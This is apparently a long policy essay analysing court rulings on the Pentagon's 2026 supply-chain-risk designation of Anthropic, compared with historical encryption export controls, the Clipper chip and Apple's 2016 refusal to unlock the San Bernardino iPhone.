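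The majority's reading of "manipulate" as controlling how a product works makes much of the statute's list unnecessary, because anyone who sabotages a product or maliciously adds a function to it is also controlling how it works. Lawyers usually read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

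The majority also said that it owed the Pentagon "more deference" on "assessments of national security". MLex's *Former US judges say designation of Anthropic as risk goes against law* (2026) summarises a brief in which 149 former judges and other groups had argued that this deference covers judgments about facts, not the meaning of a statute. The majority worked out the definition with ordinary legal tools, so I think the brief's point matters more once a supplier fits that definition. The supplier has little left to argue if the definition is broad and judges defer on whether exclusion is necessary.

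Anthropic's complaints about procedure failed too. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had given the company due process by promptly telling it about the exclusion and the reasons, and then letting it object. The chance to object was of limited use in practice, because Anthropic was appealing to the department whose secretary had already announced that his decision was final. Anthropic had also argued that Hegseth broke FASCSA's own procedures, but the majority left the exclusion in place.

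On free speech, the majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion hurt the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Its reasoning, which Reason reproduced at length, rests mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept giving it more work through 2024 and 2025. Amodei's long essay of January 2026 did not end the talks either. Hegseth acted when Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. The majority wrote that insults like those in Hegseth's post seldom provide "a sound basis" for judging whether an official acted lawfully, and that the post was mostly about access to Claude.

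### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson used the same rules of interpretation, along with the law's history, and reached the opposite result. In her view, Congress wrote FASCSA to stop "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had deceived nobody about its two restrictions, so the law did not apply. She therefore had no need to decide the free speech claim, and her dissent does not endorse Lin's finding of retaliation.

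Her sharpest criticism is that if openly controlling a product counts as manipulating it, then a supplier that is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. But Congress defined the risk in terms of what someone "may" do, wording that suits a hidden danger better than a contract clause both sides have read.

### Where the rulings really conflict

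Both courts can be right about the definition, because they applied different laws. Section 3252, which Lin applied, contains the words "adversary" and "subvert", but the FASCSA definition that the D.C. Circuit majority applied contains neither. The wording does not fully explain the disagreement, though. Henderson, who dissented, read the FASCSA definition much as Lin read Section 3252. Both thought the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" affected the meaning of the whole list, so Lin might well have joined the dissent if she had been on the D.C. Circuit.

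The rulings also do not conflict over Trump's order or Hegseth's ban on contractors, because the appeals court was reviewing only the FASCSA exclusion. Officials may have excluded Claude from military systems because Anthropic refused a contract term, and extended the punishment to the rest of its business because they resented its public statements.

That explanation does not reconcile the courts' findings about the two designations themselves. Hegseth made both on 3 March, after the same refusal and the same public dispute. Lin found that speech was a substantial reason for the Section 3252 designation, while the majority found no causal connection between speech and the designation under FASCSA. The difference in statutes cannot explain this, because the same First Amendment applies in both courts.

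The majority's timeline is good evidence that officials were not punishing Anthropic for its beliefs about AI safety, since they had known about those beliefs for years. It is weaker evidence against Lin's narrower claim that they were punishing the company for taking this dispute to the public in January and February. The timing fits both accounts, because the talks became news at about the time they were failing. Michael's memorandum favours Lin, because he counted the company's conduct in the press against it as well as its contract terms. The refusal seems to have been necessary for the designation, and the publicity seems to have made it more likely. It is unclear whether Hegseth would have gone as far against a company that refused in private.

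The courts also disagreed about due process. FASCSA has its own rules on notice and Section 3252 does not, but Lin held that the government must meet constitutional requirements even when it follows a statute. She found that Anthropic had a right to respond before the designation because the government had shown no emergency. The majority thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough. Its position is harder to understand after the Hesai ruling, in which the D.C. Circuit had just held that a company should have been heard before it was put on a list of Chinese military companies. The best argument for speed may be that a war was under way in March, but the Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for months weakens it.

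Both laws also require a finding that no milder measure would work. Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation partly because Hegseth had recited that finding without any sign that he had considered it, but the exclusion under FASCSA remained in place.

### Three invented suppliers

Suppose a company called Alder sells the Pentagon a program for planning flights. The licence forbids using it to plan armed missions without a pilot's approval, and the program requires that approval before it produces a route. Everyone in the procurement office has read the clause. Its rival, Birch, sells a similar program with no restrictions, but Birch's engineers have secretly added code that produces bad routes over one country.

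Birch is the kind of company Congress had in mind in both laws. It has sabotaged a military system, so officials could reasonably treat it as an adversary even if it is American. Alder hides nothing, so it would be safe under both Lin's reading of Section 3252 and Henderson's reading of FASCSA.

On the majority's reading of FASCSA, Alder fits the definition too, because it controls how the program operates and the program blocks certain missions. Alder even looks like the clearer case, since officials know it will enforce its restriction but can only suspect that Birch has hidden something. Yet the Pentagon can avoid Alder's restriction by reading the licence and buying elsewhere, and it can't protect itself from Birch that way. If the definition covers both companies, only the other requirements, that exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure would work, can distinguish them.

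The example of a third supplier, Cedar, is closer to Anthropic's two disputed restrictions. Cedar's licence contains the same clause as Alder's, but its program will plan any route it is asked to. If the Pentagon breaks the clause, Cedar can only complain or sue, so it is much harder to argue that Cedar controls the program's operation. The majority could uphold Anthropic's exclusion without settling Cedar's case, because Anthropic also trains restrictions into Claude, and those had already blocked some government users' requests. But the judges counted uncertainty over the contract terms as a further reason to uphold the exclusion, so a future defence secretary could cite the ruling against Cedar as well.

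A limit on use does not automatically make a supplier a security risk, because the law covers only information technology and an official must still make the required findings. But almost any limit that a product enforces by itself now seems to fit the definition, such as a lock that keeps out the 501st user when an agency has paid for 500. No sensible official would call that a threat to national security, and a court might well stop one who did. Because the definition no longer protects suppliers from such a claim, they depend on officials' good sense and judges' willingness to review their decisions.

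CCIA warned, reasonably, that the ruling could turn FASCSA into a way to coerce suppliers. Only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges under that law, so its reading applies to suppliers everywhere unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. An official who finds Section 3252 too narrow after Lin's ruling can use FASCSA instead, as Hegseth did.

### The litigation since September

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition, in which Anthropic claims that the ruling gives "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

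The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and courts of appeals rarely grant such petitions, but Henderson's dissent and the disagreement with Lin make this one a better candidate than most.

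In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order of March on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit would also hear any appeal from the August judgment. If it upheld Lin's finding of retaliation while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, two federal appeals courts would disagree about why Hegseth acted on 3 March, and the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take up the dispute.

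## Encryption as a weapon: export controls and the Clipper chip

Long before the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the US government spent more than twenty years arguing with American researchers and software companies over whether their work on encryption endangered national security. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s, nearly all customers for serious encryption were governments. Then banks and computer companies began to need it too, and officials had to decide whether to keep treating it as a weapon.

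### How cryptography became a munition

After the Second World War, the US State Department licensed exports of munitions, and the Commerce Department licensed exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that the State Department classed all cryptography as munitions, whatever its strength or purpose. The department relied mainly on advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. This arrangement made sense while almost nobody outside government wanted cryptographic equipment.

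Classifying an encryption product as a munition made a great difference to its seller. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), the State Department had no deadline for deciding on a munitions licence and could refuse one on grounds as general as the national interest, and courts could not review the decision. The Commerce Department, which licensed other products, had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds to refuse, and had to consider whether the buyer could get an equivalent product from another country.

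The export rules also weakened the encryption Americans used, although no law restricted encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and two versions of a product cost more to market and support than one, so many firms sold everyone the weaker version that could be exported. Netscape, which made an early web browser, sold a strongly encrypted version in shops, but most Americans used the version it offered online, which had weak encryption because foreigners could download it.

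Officials applied an old category to new products, and the exceptional treatment became routine without anyone having to make a speech, much as the Paris School would expect.

### The 1977 letter and voluntary review

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had published Hellman's work, and in July 1977 one of its members, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn it that publishing on cryptography might break the arms export rules, and that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect". Reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA.

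Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that he could legally publish but might still face prosecution. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine, the lawyer also told him informally that the university would defend him but couldn't go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium that October. They stood on stage while Hellman, who had a professor's job and better legal protection, presented the papers for them. The government prosecuted nobody.

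The letter is poor evidence of an NSA campaign, because a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. But the agency did want control over publication. Its new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, first sought a law like the one that restricts atomic secrets, but his bill was "dead on arrival", according to an internal NSA history. The Patent Office, meanwhile, had ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or risk two years in prison, though it withdrew the order after protests.

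Inman settled for voluntary review. A study group that included the NSA's general counsel had rejected compulsory review, partly because its members couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the system they proposed, in which authors would send papers to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency could suggest cuts or delays, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, but nobody had to take part or comply. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. The agency still feared that a "blockbuster" paper would be published despite the system, while Davida, the study group's only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

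These researchers showed a kind of restraint, though at the government's request. They gave up little by doing so while the field had a few dozen people publishing fewer than a hundred papers a year. The arrangement lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because uses for cryptography had multiplied. He also said that encryption had spread more slowly than he expected, so the NSA lost less foreign intelligence than he had feared.

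### The 40-bit limit

Once officials found they could not control research, they focused on products. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, that programs using approved methods could get quick export clearance if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. If the method has no other flaw, an attacker has to try the keys one after another, and will on average find the right one halfway through. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did this in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, a search through every key would take:

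| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 46 billion years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

Attackers can also divide the work among many machines, and computers keep getting faster. A 40-bit key might protect a message for a few days against one determined student, but medical records and a company's plans for next year need to stay secret for much longer.

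The limit did not fully suit the NSA either. An agency that intercepts huge numbers of messages has a fraction of a second to decide whether each is worth recording, and can't spend even a minute decrypting it first. Widespread weak encryption would therefore have obstructed mass eavesdropping, even though it gave each user little protection. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought the number was probably a political compromise.

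Officials also let banks export encryption of any strength for financial transactions, because the global financial system needed it. This was sensible, but in doing so they conceded that strong encryption could serve the national interest. As shops and their customers began sending payments online, it became hard to explain why only banks should have strong encryption.

### Philip Zimmermann and PGP

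Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience of cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies spread over the internet and out of the country. Between 1993 and 1996, federal prosecutors investigated whether he had illegally exported a munition, and a grand jury in San Jose spent more than a year on the case. The prosecutors dropped it without giving a reason.

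Diffie and Landau suspect that the government gave up on prosecuting Zimmermann partly because MIT Press had published a book of PGP's source code, the instructions as programmers write them. The book used a typeface that a scanner could easily read, so anyone abroad could buy it, scan it and have the program. The government did not try to stop the sale, and later maintained that it controlled source code only in electronic form. A prosecutor would have had to persuade a jury that Zimmermann committed a crime by releasing a text that a university press could sell. That is a plausible reason for not prosecuting him, but nobody in the government confirmed it.

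The investigation still put one man at risk of prison for three years. It did nothing to get the program back.

### The Clipper chip and key escrow

In 1992 AT&T began developing an encrypted phone for ordinary customers. That year, in a classified report quoted in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the FBI warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". The NSA hurried to finish an alternative, and on 16 April 1993 the new Clinton administration announced it as the Clipper chip.

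Clipper used 80-bit keys, which made it enormously stronger than anything a company could easily export. But it relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the keys so that the state can obtain them. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) and the questions and answers issued with it, the system would work like this:

1. A contractor programs each chip with its own secret key, and phone makers put the chips in their products.
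2. The contractor splits a copy of the key into two parts and deposits them with two separate bodies. Neither part is enough to decrypt a call.
3. Two people with Clipper phones talk, and anyone tapping the line hears only noise.
4. Police who want to listen get legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order.
5. They identify the phone from a serial number that the chip sends with the call, and show their authority to both bodies.
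6. Each body hands over its part. The police combine the two and can then decrypt the phone's calls.

Splitting the key protected users against one corrupt official or one burglary, but not against someone who broke into both databases or against abuse by the government itself. Users also had to trust an encryption method that the NSA kept secret, although officials invited a panel of outside experts to examine it.

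The White House described the scheme as voluntary, but the government was not entirely neutral. The Attorney General would buy several thousand devices to start the market. In the accompanying document, which May (1993) circulated in *White House Public Encryption Management Fact Sheet*, officials said that the Attorney General "shall request" manufacturers to install the chips. Asked whether the government would restrict other encryption if Clipper failed, the White House left the question to a policy review and added that it was not saying every American was entitled to "an unbreakable commercial encryption product".

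*Clipper Meets Apple vs. FBI* (Schulze, 2017) uses securitization theory to compare this debate with the 2016 debate over a locked iPhone. Schulze coded 22 documents from the first and 42 from the second. Officials in both named criminals and terrorists as the threat, and public safety and national security as the things to protect. Schulze treats access to encrypted messages as the extraordinary measure, but a wiretap under a court order is ordinary police work. The unusual part was asking manufacturers to design their products around future wiretaps.

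The government's attempt to present encryption as a security threat failed to persuade the people whose cooperation it needed. The Clipper scheme was voluntary, so it depended on phone makers and their customers. In a 1994 CNN poll, about 80 per cent of Americans opposed Clipper. Critics kept asking why a criminal would choose a phone whose calls he knew the police could decrypt, and a cryptographer found a security flaw in the system. Only 10,000 to 15,000 of the phones were sold, and most of the buyers were government bodies.

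Although the public would not buy phones with escrowed keys, Congress accepted part of the argument. In 1994 it gave the government power to make telephone carriers build wiretapping into their networks, to preserve the existing ability to tap phone lines.

### How the threat claim lost its hold

Before the 1990s the NSA had defended export controls mostly in private. Once the argument became public, officials needed a reason that they could discuss. Most American interception was aimed at other countries, many of them friendly, and no one wanted to dwell on that, so officials talked about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Diffie and Landau argue that this approach gradually lost the support of the intelligence agencies, because proposals built around police work, with individual court orders, offered little to an agency that wanted to eavesdrop broadly and invisibly.

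Congress had meanwhile asked for an independent study. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, chose a committee of sixteen, including Hellman and a former deputy director of the NSA. Thirteen had security clearances and received secret briefings, so they could judge a claim officials had often made to critics, some version of "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us". In the committee's report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the cleared members said that the secret details were not particularly relevant to the general shape of policy.

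The committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. According to the National Academies' *Executive Summary*, encryption could hamper criminal investigations and foreign intelligence, and the government should relax export controls without abolishing them. But encryption also protected banks, power grids and trade secrets from foreign spies. The committee was making its own national security argument, with different things to protect, and officials found that harder to dismiss than an argument about privacy.

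In a letter to the Senate the next year, the committee's chairman, the law professor Kenneth Dam, wrote that he knew of no wiretap order that encryption had frustrated, and that the FBI's director had acknowledged criminals were making little use of it (Dam, 1997). The FBI could reasonably say that it was warning about the future, but Dam argued that the country should collect data on the problem before redesigning its communications around it.

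Public demonstrations discredited the limits on key length. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations to break a 40-bit message in eight days. The message was a test order sent to Netscape's online shop, so people could easily imagine their own credit card number in its place. In 1997 volunteers linked 14,000 computers over the internet and, after several months, broke a message protected by the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's standard for unclassified information. Dam was impressed but still thought 56 bits were enough for most businesses, since few thieves would go to so much trouble for one message.

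Foreign competition is harder to assess. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, and critics of the controls often cited its survey. The National Research Council reviewed the literature for some of the foreign products and found elementary mistakes, including a program that accepted a one-character key. Few foreign firms built encryption into general software, where most people would use it. The council therefore accepted that American controls had slowed the spread of encryption, but warned that the controls might create the foreign competitors the industry feared.

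The export controls were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the code of a new encryption method online. He refused to apply for an export licence and argued that the requirement violated his freedom of speech. He won in a federal district court in 1996 and in the Ninth Circuit in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case over code he wanted to post for his students. He lost in the district court. In April 2000 a federal appeals court agreed that source code was protected speech, but by then the main relaxation of the controls had already happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* mentions rulings from both California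 and Ohio. Neither man obtained a final judgment that the controls were unconstitutional.

### From the munitions list to the 2000 rules

The administration loosened its export controls slowly. At the end of 1996 it took most encryption off the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department's control, but many of the same officials moved to Commerce too, and exporters doubted that much would change. The administration also offered to let companies export 56-bit products in 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop systems with "key recovery", a new name for escrow, a term that by then had a bad reputation.

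The bargain made the government's claim that 56-bit encryption was too dangerous to export look doubtful, because a company's promise to build something else later did not make the exported product any safer. The government was using export permission to get the access that customers had refused to provide through Clipper. It dropped the condition in September 1998 and eased export controls on 56-bit products, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

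Several members of Congress had been trying since 1996 to take the decision away from the administration. Their bill, later called the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, never had enough support to override the veto President Clinton promised. But in 1999 it passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was headed for a floor vote. On 16 September Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced that the government would relax the rules itself. The new regulations took effect on 14 January 2000 and mostly stopped restricting exports by key length.

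The government kept some controls. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, the government still reviewed encryption products before sale, required reports afterwards, and could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern". Systems for protecting large communications networks did not qualify for the easier treatment given to retail software, because American intelligence most wanted to tap those networks. People who published free source code had to notify the government. Equipment designed for military use stayed on the munitions list. Fifteen months later, eWeek's *Crypto Headache* reported that some companies still found the process complicated.

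### Which causes mattered most

Commercial demand, working through Congress, seems to have mattered most. Researchers had objected to the controls since 1977, but the export rules changed little until the internet gave large companies a reason to sell strong encryption to everyone. The administration made its final retreat just as the SAFE bill approached a vote. By changing its own regulations, it kept the power to change them again, which a statute would have taken away. Diffie and Landau give a similar account. They are not neutral, since Diffie had helped start the dispute and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in exports, but the order of events supports their account.

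The military's own needs probably made the retreat easier. To save money, the Pentagon wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, and companies would not put strong encryption in that software as long as they could not export it. Diffie and Landau add in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the NSA approved the 2000 rules knowing they would leave it unable to read some traffic.

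The other causes were weaker or less direct. The demonstrations made the 40-bit limit indefensible, but they could equally have led to a 56-bit limit that lasted for years. The National Research Council's report had no visible immediate effect, though it gave legislators a respectable authority to cite, and the 1998 rules resembled its advice on 56-bit encryption. Bernstein's victory in 1999 created a risk that the Supreme Court would strike down controls on source code. Free software was also hard to control in practice because it often had no single manufacturer to regulate. Foreign competition can explain the second relaxation but not the first. It was mostly a prediction in 1996 but had become more serious by June 2000, when the European Union ended export controls among its members and close partners. Washington matched that change a month later.

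Encryption does make eavesdropping harder, as officials had feared, but they came to believe its benefits outweighed this drawback. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. Desecuritization was fairly complete, since even a terrorist attack did not revive the argument that encryption called for emergency measures.

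### How far the comparison with AI goes

Officials used their power in similar ways in the export control dispute and the Anthropic case. In both cases, they applied a category meant for weapons to a commercial product, under rules that gave them wide discretion and judges little or no role. They also asked the public to trust evidence it could not see. They were partly right about the danger, though critics of both policies can be slow to admit it.

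But in the encryption dispute, companies wanted to distribute their products as widely as possible and the state wanted to restrict them. Netscape, for example, asked to sell stronger encryption in France. Anthropic, whereas, wanted to restrict its technology for safety reasons, and the state wanted it without limits. The relaxation of export controls in 2000 was a victory for wider distribution, so it is weak evidence that governments eventually give way to companies that want restrictions. Today's export controls on AI models have the same limitation as a comparison.

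Only the refusal of key escrow resembles restraint. A phone maker that declined to install Clipper chose not to build something it could have built, and critics argued on safety grounds that a store of keys would attract thieves and foreign spies. The government answered that phones without escrow would shelter criminals and terrorists. The resemblance is partial, because many firms may simply have expected the product not to sell. The penalty for refusing was also mild. A company that rejected key recovery in 1997 lost some export sales, but no official called it an enemy of the country or told other firms to stop dealing with it.

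The reasons Clipper failed also offer AI developers limited reassurance. The government needed millions of people to buy phones with escrowed keys, and they could defeat the plan by not buying them. The Pentagon buys military AI itself, so it needs only one capable supplier to accept its terms. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

Commercial interest did much to defeat export controls, but it is a much less reliable source of support for AI developers' restrictions. In the 1990s rival software companies could lobby together because all of them would sell more if the rules changed. A developer that refuses a military use gives up a sale that a rival can take. Trade associations did support Anthropic in court, but they were worried that the government could exclude any supplier, and were not defending limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons.

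Zimmermann had to release PGP only once. After people had copied it, the program would still have worked even if he had changed his mind or gone to prison. An AI developer's usage restriction, however, protects people only while the company keeps insisting on it, through each new contract and model.

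## Going dark: when Apple refused to unlock a phone

The closest precedent for Anthropic's refusal is Apple's refusal in 2016 to write software that would help the FBI open a dead terrorist's iPhone. Unlike the software companies of the 1990s, Apple was refusing to make something it could have made, because it considered the software dangerous. Prosecutors answered that Apple was shielding evidence of a mass murder by refusing.

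### The FBI's claim

In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones by default with keys the company did not hold. That October the FBI's director, James Comey, responded in *Going Dark* (Comey, 2014), a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He used "going dark" to describe two problems. Police with a wiretap order might be unable to read messages in transit between phones, and police with a search warrant might be unable to read what was stored on a phone they had seized. Techdirt's *FBI Director Continues His Attack On Technology, Privacy And Encryption* quotes him calling this "a significant public safety problem".

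Comey was talking about evidence that the FBI might fail to get "even with lawful authority" (The Washington Times, 2014), a narrower claim than his critics sometimes suggested. He could therefore say he wanted only what a judge had already allowed. But he gave little proof of harm. Tom's Guide's *FBI Head* criticized him for citing no case in which access to an encrypted phone could have made the difference between life and death.

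Schulze's comparison of the Clipper and iPhone debates also objects to the "going dark" metaphor. Police in 2016 could draw on location records, social networks and data about who had contacted whom, far more than they had in 1993, so they were losing access to one source while gaining access to many others. That is true, but the sources are not interchangeable, since location records can show that two people met without revealing what they planned.

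President Barack Obama decided not to seek a law on the matter. In 2015, months before a terrorist attack, the *Washington Post* published an internal message from the intelligence community. Its author wrote that the mood in Congress was hostile but "could turn in the event of a terrorist attack".

### What the FBI wanted Apple to write

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, shot and killed 14 people and injured 22 in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a shoot-out with police that day. The FBI found an iPhone that belonged to Farook's employer, the county. The county agreed to a search, and a judge had issued a warrant.

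Decker, Donahue and colleagues (2016), in *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply*, wrote for the government that the phone's last online backup dated from 19 October, more than six weeks before the attack, so investigators had no backup of any later data. Earlier data suggested that Farook had been in touch with some of the people he later killed.

The phone had a numeric passcode, and after ten wrong guesses it might permanently destroy the key to its data. If the code had four digits, there were 10,000 possibilities, so ten guesses gave the FBI one chance in a thousand. On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to do three things:

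1. Bypass or disable the function that could erase the phone.
2. Let the FBI submit guesses electronically instead of typing them on the screen.
3. Remove any delay that the phone's software added between guesses.

The hardware would still need about 80 milliseconds to check each guess. At that speed a computer could try every four-digit code in about 13 minutes and every six-digit code in less than a day.

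The FBI could not write the software itself, because an iPhone accepts system software only if Apple has digitally signed it. Pym suggested that Apple produce a signed file that would run in the phone's temporary memory without changing the stored data. Apple would code the file with the phone's unique identifier so that it worked only on that phone. The company could keep the phone on its premises while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely.

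Apple refused the same day. In *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), the company told the public that the government wanted "something we consider too dangerous to create". It compared the software to a master key that could open hundreds of millions of locks and warned that nobody could guarantee it would be used on only one phone.

Both sides overstated their case. The file Pym described would not have opened anybody else's phone, and a thief who changed the identifier would have needed Apple to sign it again. But most of the work was in writing the software the first time. After that, a court could order Apple to put in a new identifier and sign the result. Zwillinger (2016), a lawyer for Apple, told a New York judge that the company had already received further orders of this kind, and Schulze notes that Comey testified that the FBI had around 600 other iPhones to unlock. The more convincing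 danger was that Apple would routinely keep such a tool ready and many people would handle it.

### The argument over a law from 1789

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help agents record the numbers a suspect dialled. The justices considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how much the order would burden it, and whether investigators needed its help.

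Prosecutors argued that Apple met all three conditions. They said Apple had designed the lock and only Apple could remove it. On the burden, *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (Decker, Donahue and Wilkison, 2016) cited Apple's estimate that the job might take as few as six of its 100,000 employees two weeks.

Apple answered that Congress had already specified in its 1994 wiretapping law when companies must help with decryption. Apple also argued that forcing its engineers to write code was compelled speech, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). *Apple Says FBI Seeks ‘Dangerous Power’* (Hackett, 2016) quotes the company as saying that this was "not a case about one isolated iPhone".

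The prosecutors also attacked Apple's motives. They blamed the problem on a "deliberate marketing decision" and called the company's rhetoric "corrosive" of the courts and the elected branches of government. Hegseth's complaint about "corporate virtue-signaling" is a cruder version of the same charge. The charge had some basis in Apple's case, since the company's website told customers that, unlike its competitors, it could not bypass their passcodes. Apple had also obeyed All Writs Act orders for older phones until 2015. But Apple could profit from its phones' security and still be right that creating a way to bypass it was dangerous.

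On 29 February Orenstein, a judge in New York, ruled for Apple in a separate case, about a drug dealer's phone. His ruling, *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (2016), concluded that the All Writs Act did not allow the order the government wanted. ZwillGen's *NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data* (2016) quotes him as saying that the question was whether the Act already settled the matter, not whether the government should have this power. ZwillGen was Apple's law firm, but its account of the ruling is accurate.

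Orenstein's ruling is weak support for Apple's safety argument, because the New York phone ran an older system that Apple could get into without writing anything new. The danger Apple described was therefore smallest in the case it won. Orenstein also rejected a claim that has come up again in the Anthropic dispute, that a firm owes the government help because it has benefited from being American. According to PBS's *NY judge U.S. cannot make Apple provide iPhone data*, he wrote that officials could use this argument to condemn "any citizen's chosen form of dissent".

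Neither case produced a ruling from a higher court. On 21 March, the day before the California hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party might be able to open the phone. The FBI had the data a week later (Choi, 2017), and Pym cancelled her order on 29 March (Pym, 2016, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*). The government had appealed against Orenstein's ruling, but in April somebody supplied the passcode to the other phone, and prosecutors dropped that case too.

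### How well the claim held up

The public did not clearly take either side. In a Pew survey in February, 51 per cent of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone. Schulze writes that later polls, using different methods, favoured Apple, but a CBS News and *New York Times* poll in March still found 50 per cent for unlocking and 45 per cent against. Opinion had been far more one-sided over the Clipper chip, but pollsters had not asked about that just after a deadly attack.

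In March 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported on whether the FBI had misled Congress and the court. He found no evidence that the FBI could open the phone when Comey testified that it could not. But the unit handling the phone had not asked all of the FBI's technical teams for help. When the head of another unit heard about the problem, shortly before the government went to court, he contacted a company that was already about 90 per cent of the way to a solution. A senior FBI official had worried that the first unit's head did not want a technical solution because he hoped to beat Apple in court.

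The inspector general mainly blamed poor communication, but prosecutors had told a court that only Apple could help when their own colleagues had not finished looking for another way to unlock the phone. Hegseth's finding that no milder measure would work had the same weakness.

The FBI overstated how many phones it had been unable to open. Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, repeatedly cited a figure of nearly 7,800 locked devices in a single year. In May 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The FBI had drawn on three separate databases and counted some phones more than once, which it blamed on programming errors.

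Still, even 1,000 locked phones mean 1,000 searches that investigators had legal authority to make but couldn't. Farook's phone held little of value, but nobody could have known that without opening it, and an empty phone can help to rule out accomplices. The FBI had a stronger example after December 2019, when a Saudi air force trainee killed three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. The bureau needed more than four months to get into his two iPhones. Wray and the attorney general, William Barr, then announced that the phones had revealed his contacts with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. Investigators got this important evidence late and at considerable cost, though they got into the phones without Apple's help in unlocking them.

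### The same threats, different defences

Schulze wanted to know whether the debates of 1993 and 2016 were the same. He started with prominent documents and followed their references to others, then read the most frequently mentioned documents more closely. He took some codes, such as threats and referent objects, from securitization theory and developed the rest as he read. Finally, he counted how often each argument appeared.

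Officials' arguments hardly changed between 1993 and 2016. Across the two debates, Schulze counted 39 appeals to a warrant or court order as grounds for access, 31 mentions of terrorists and 27 of criminals. Officials emphasized drug traffickers more in the first debate, and terrorists and child molesters more in the second. In both, they acknowledged that encryption protects privacy and business secrets, and asked for a balance.

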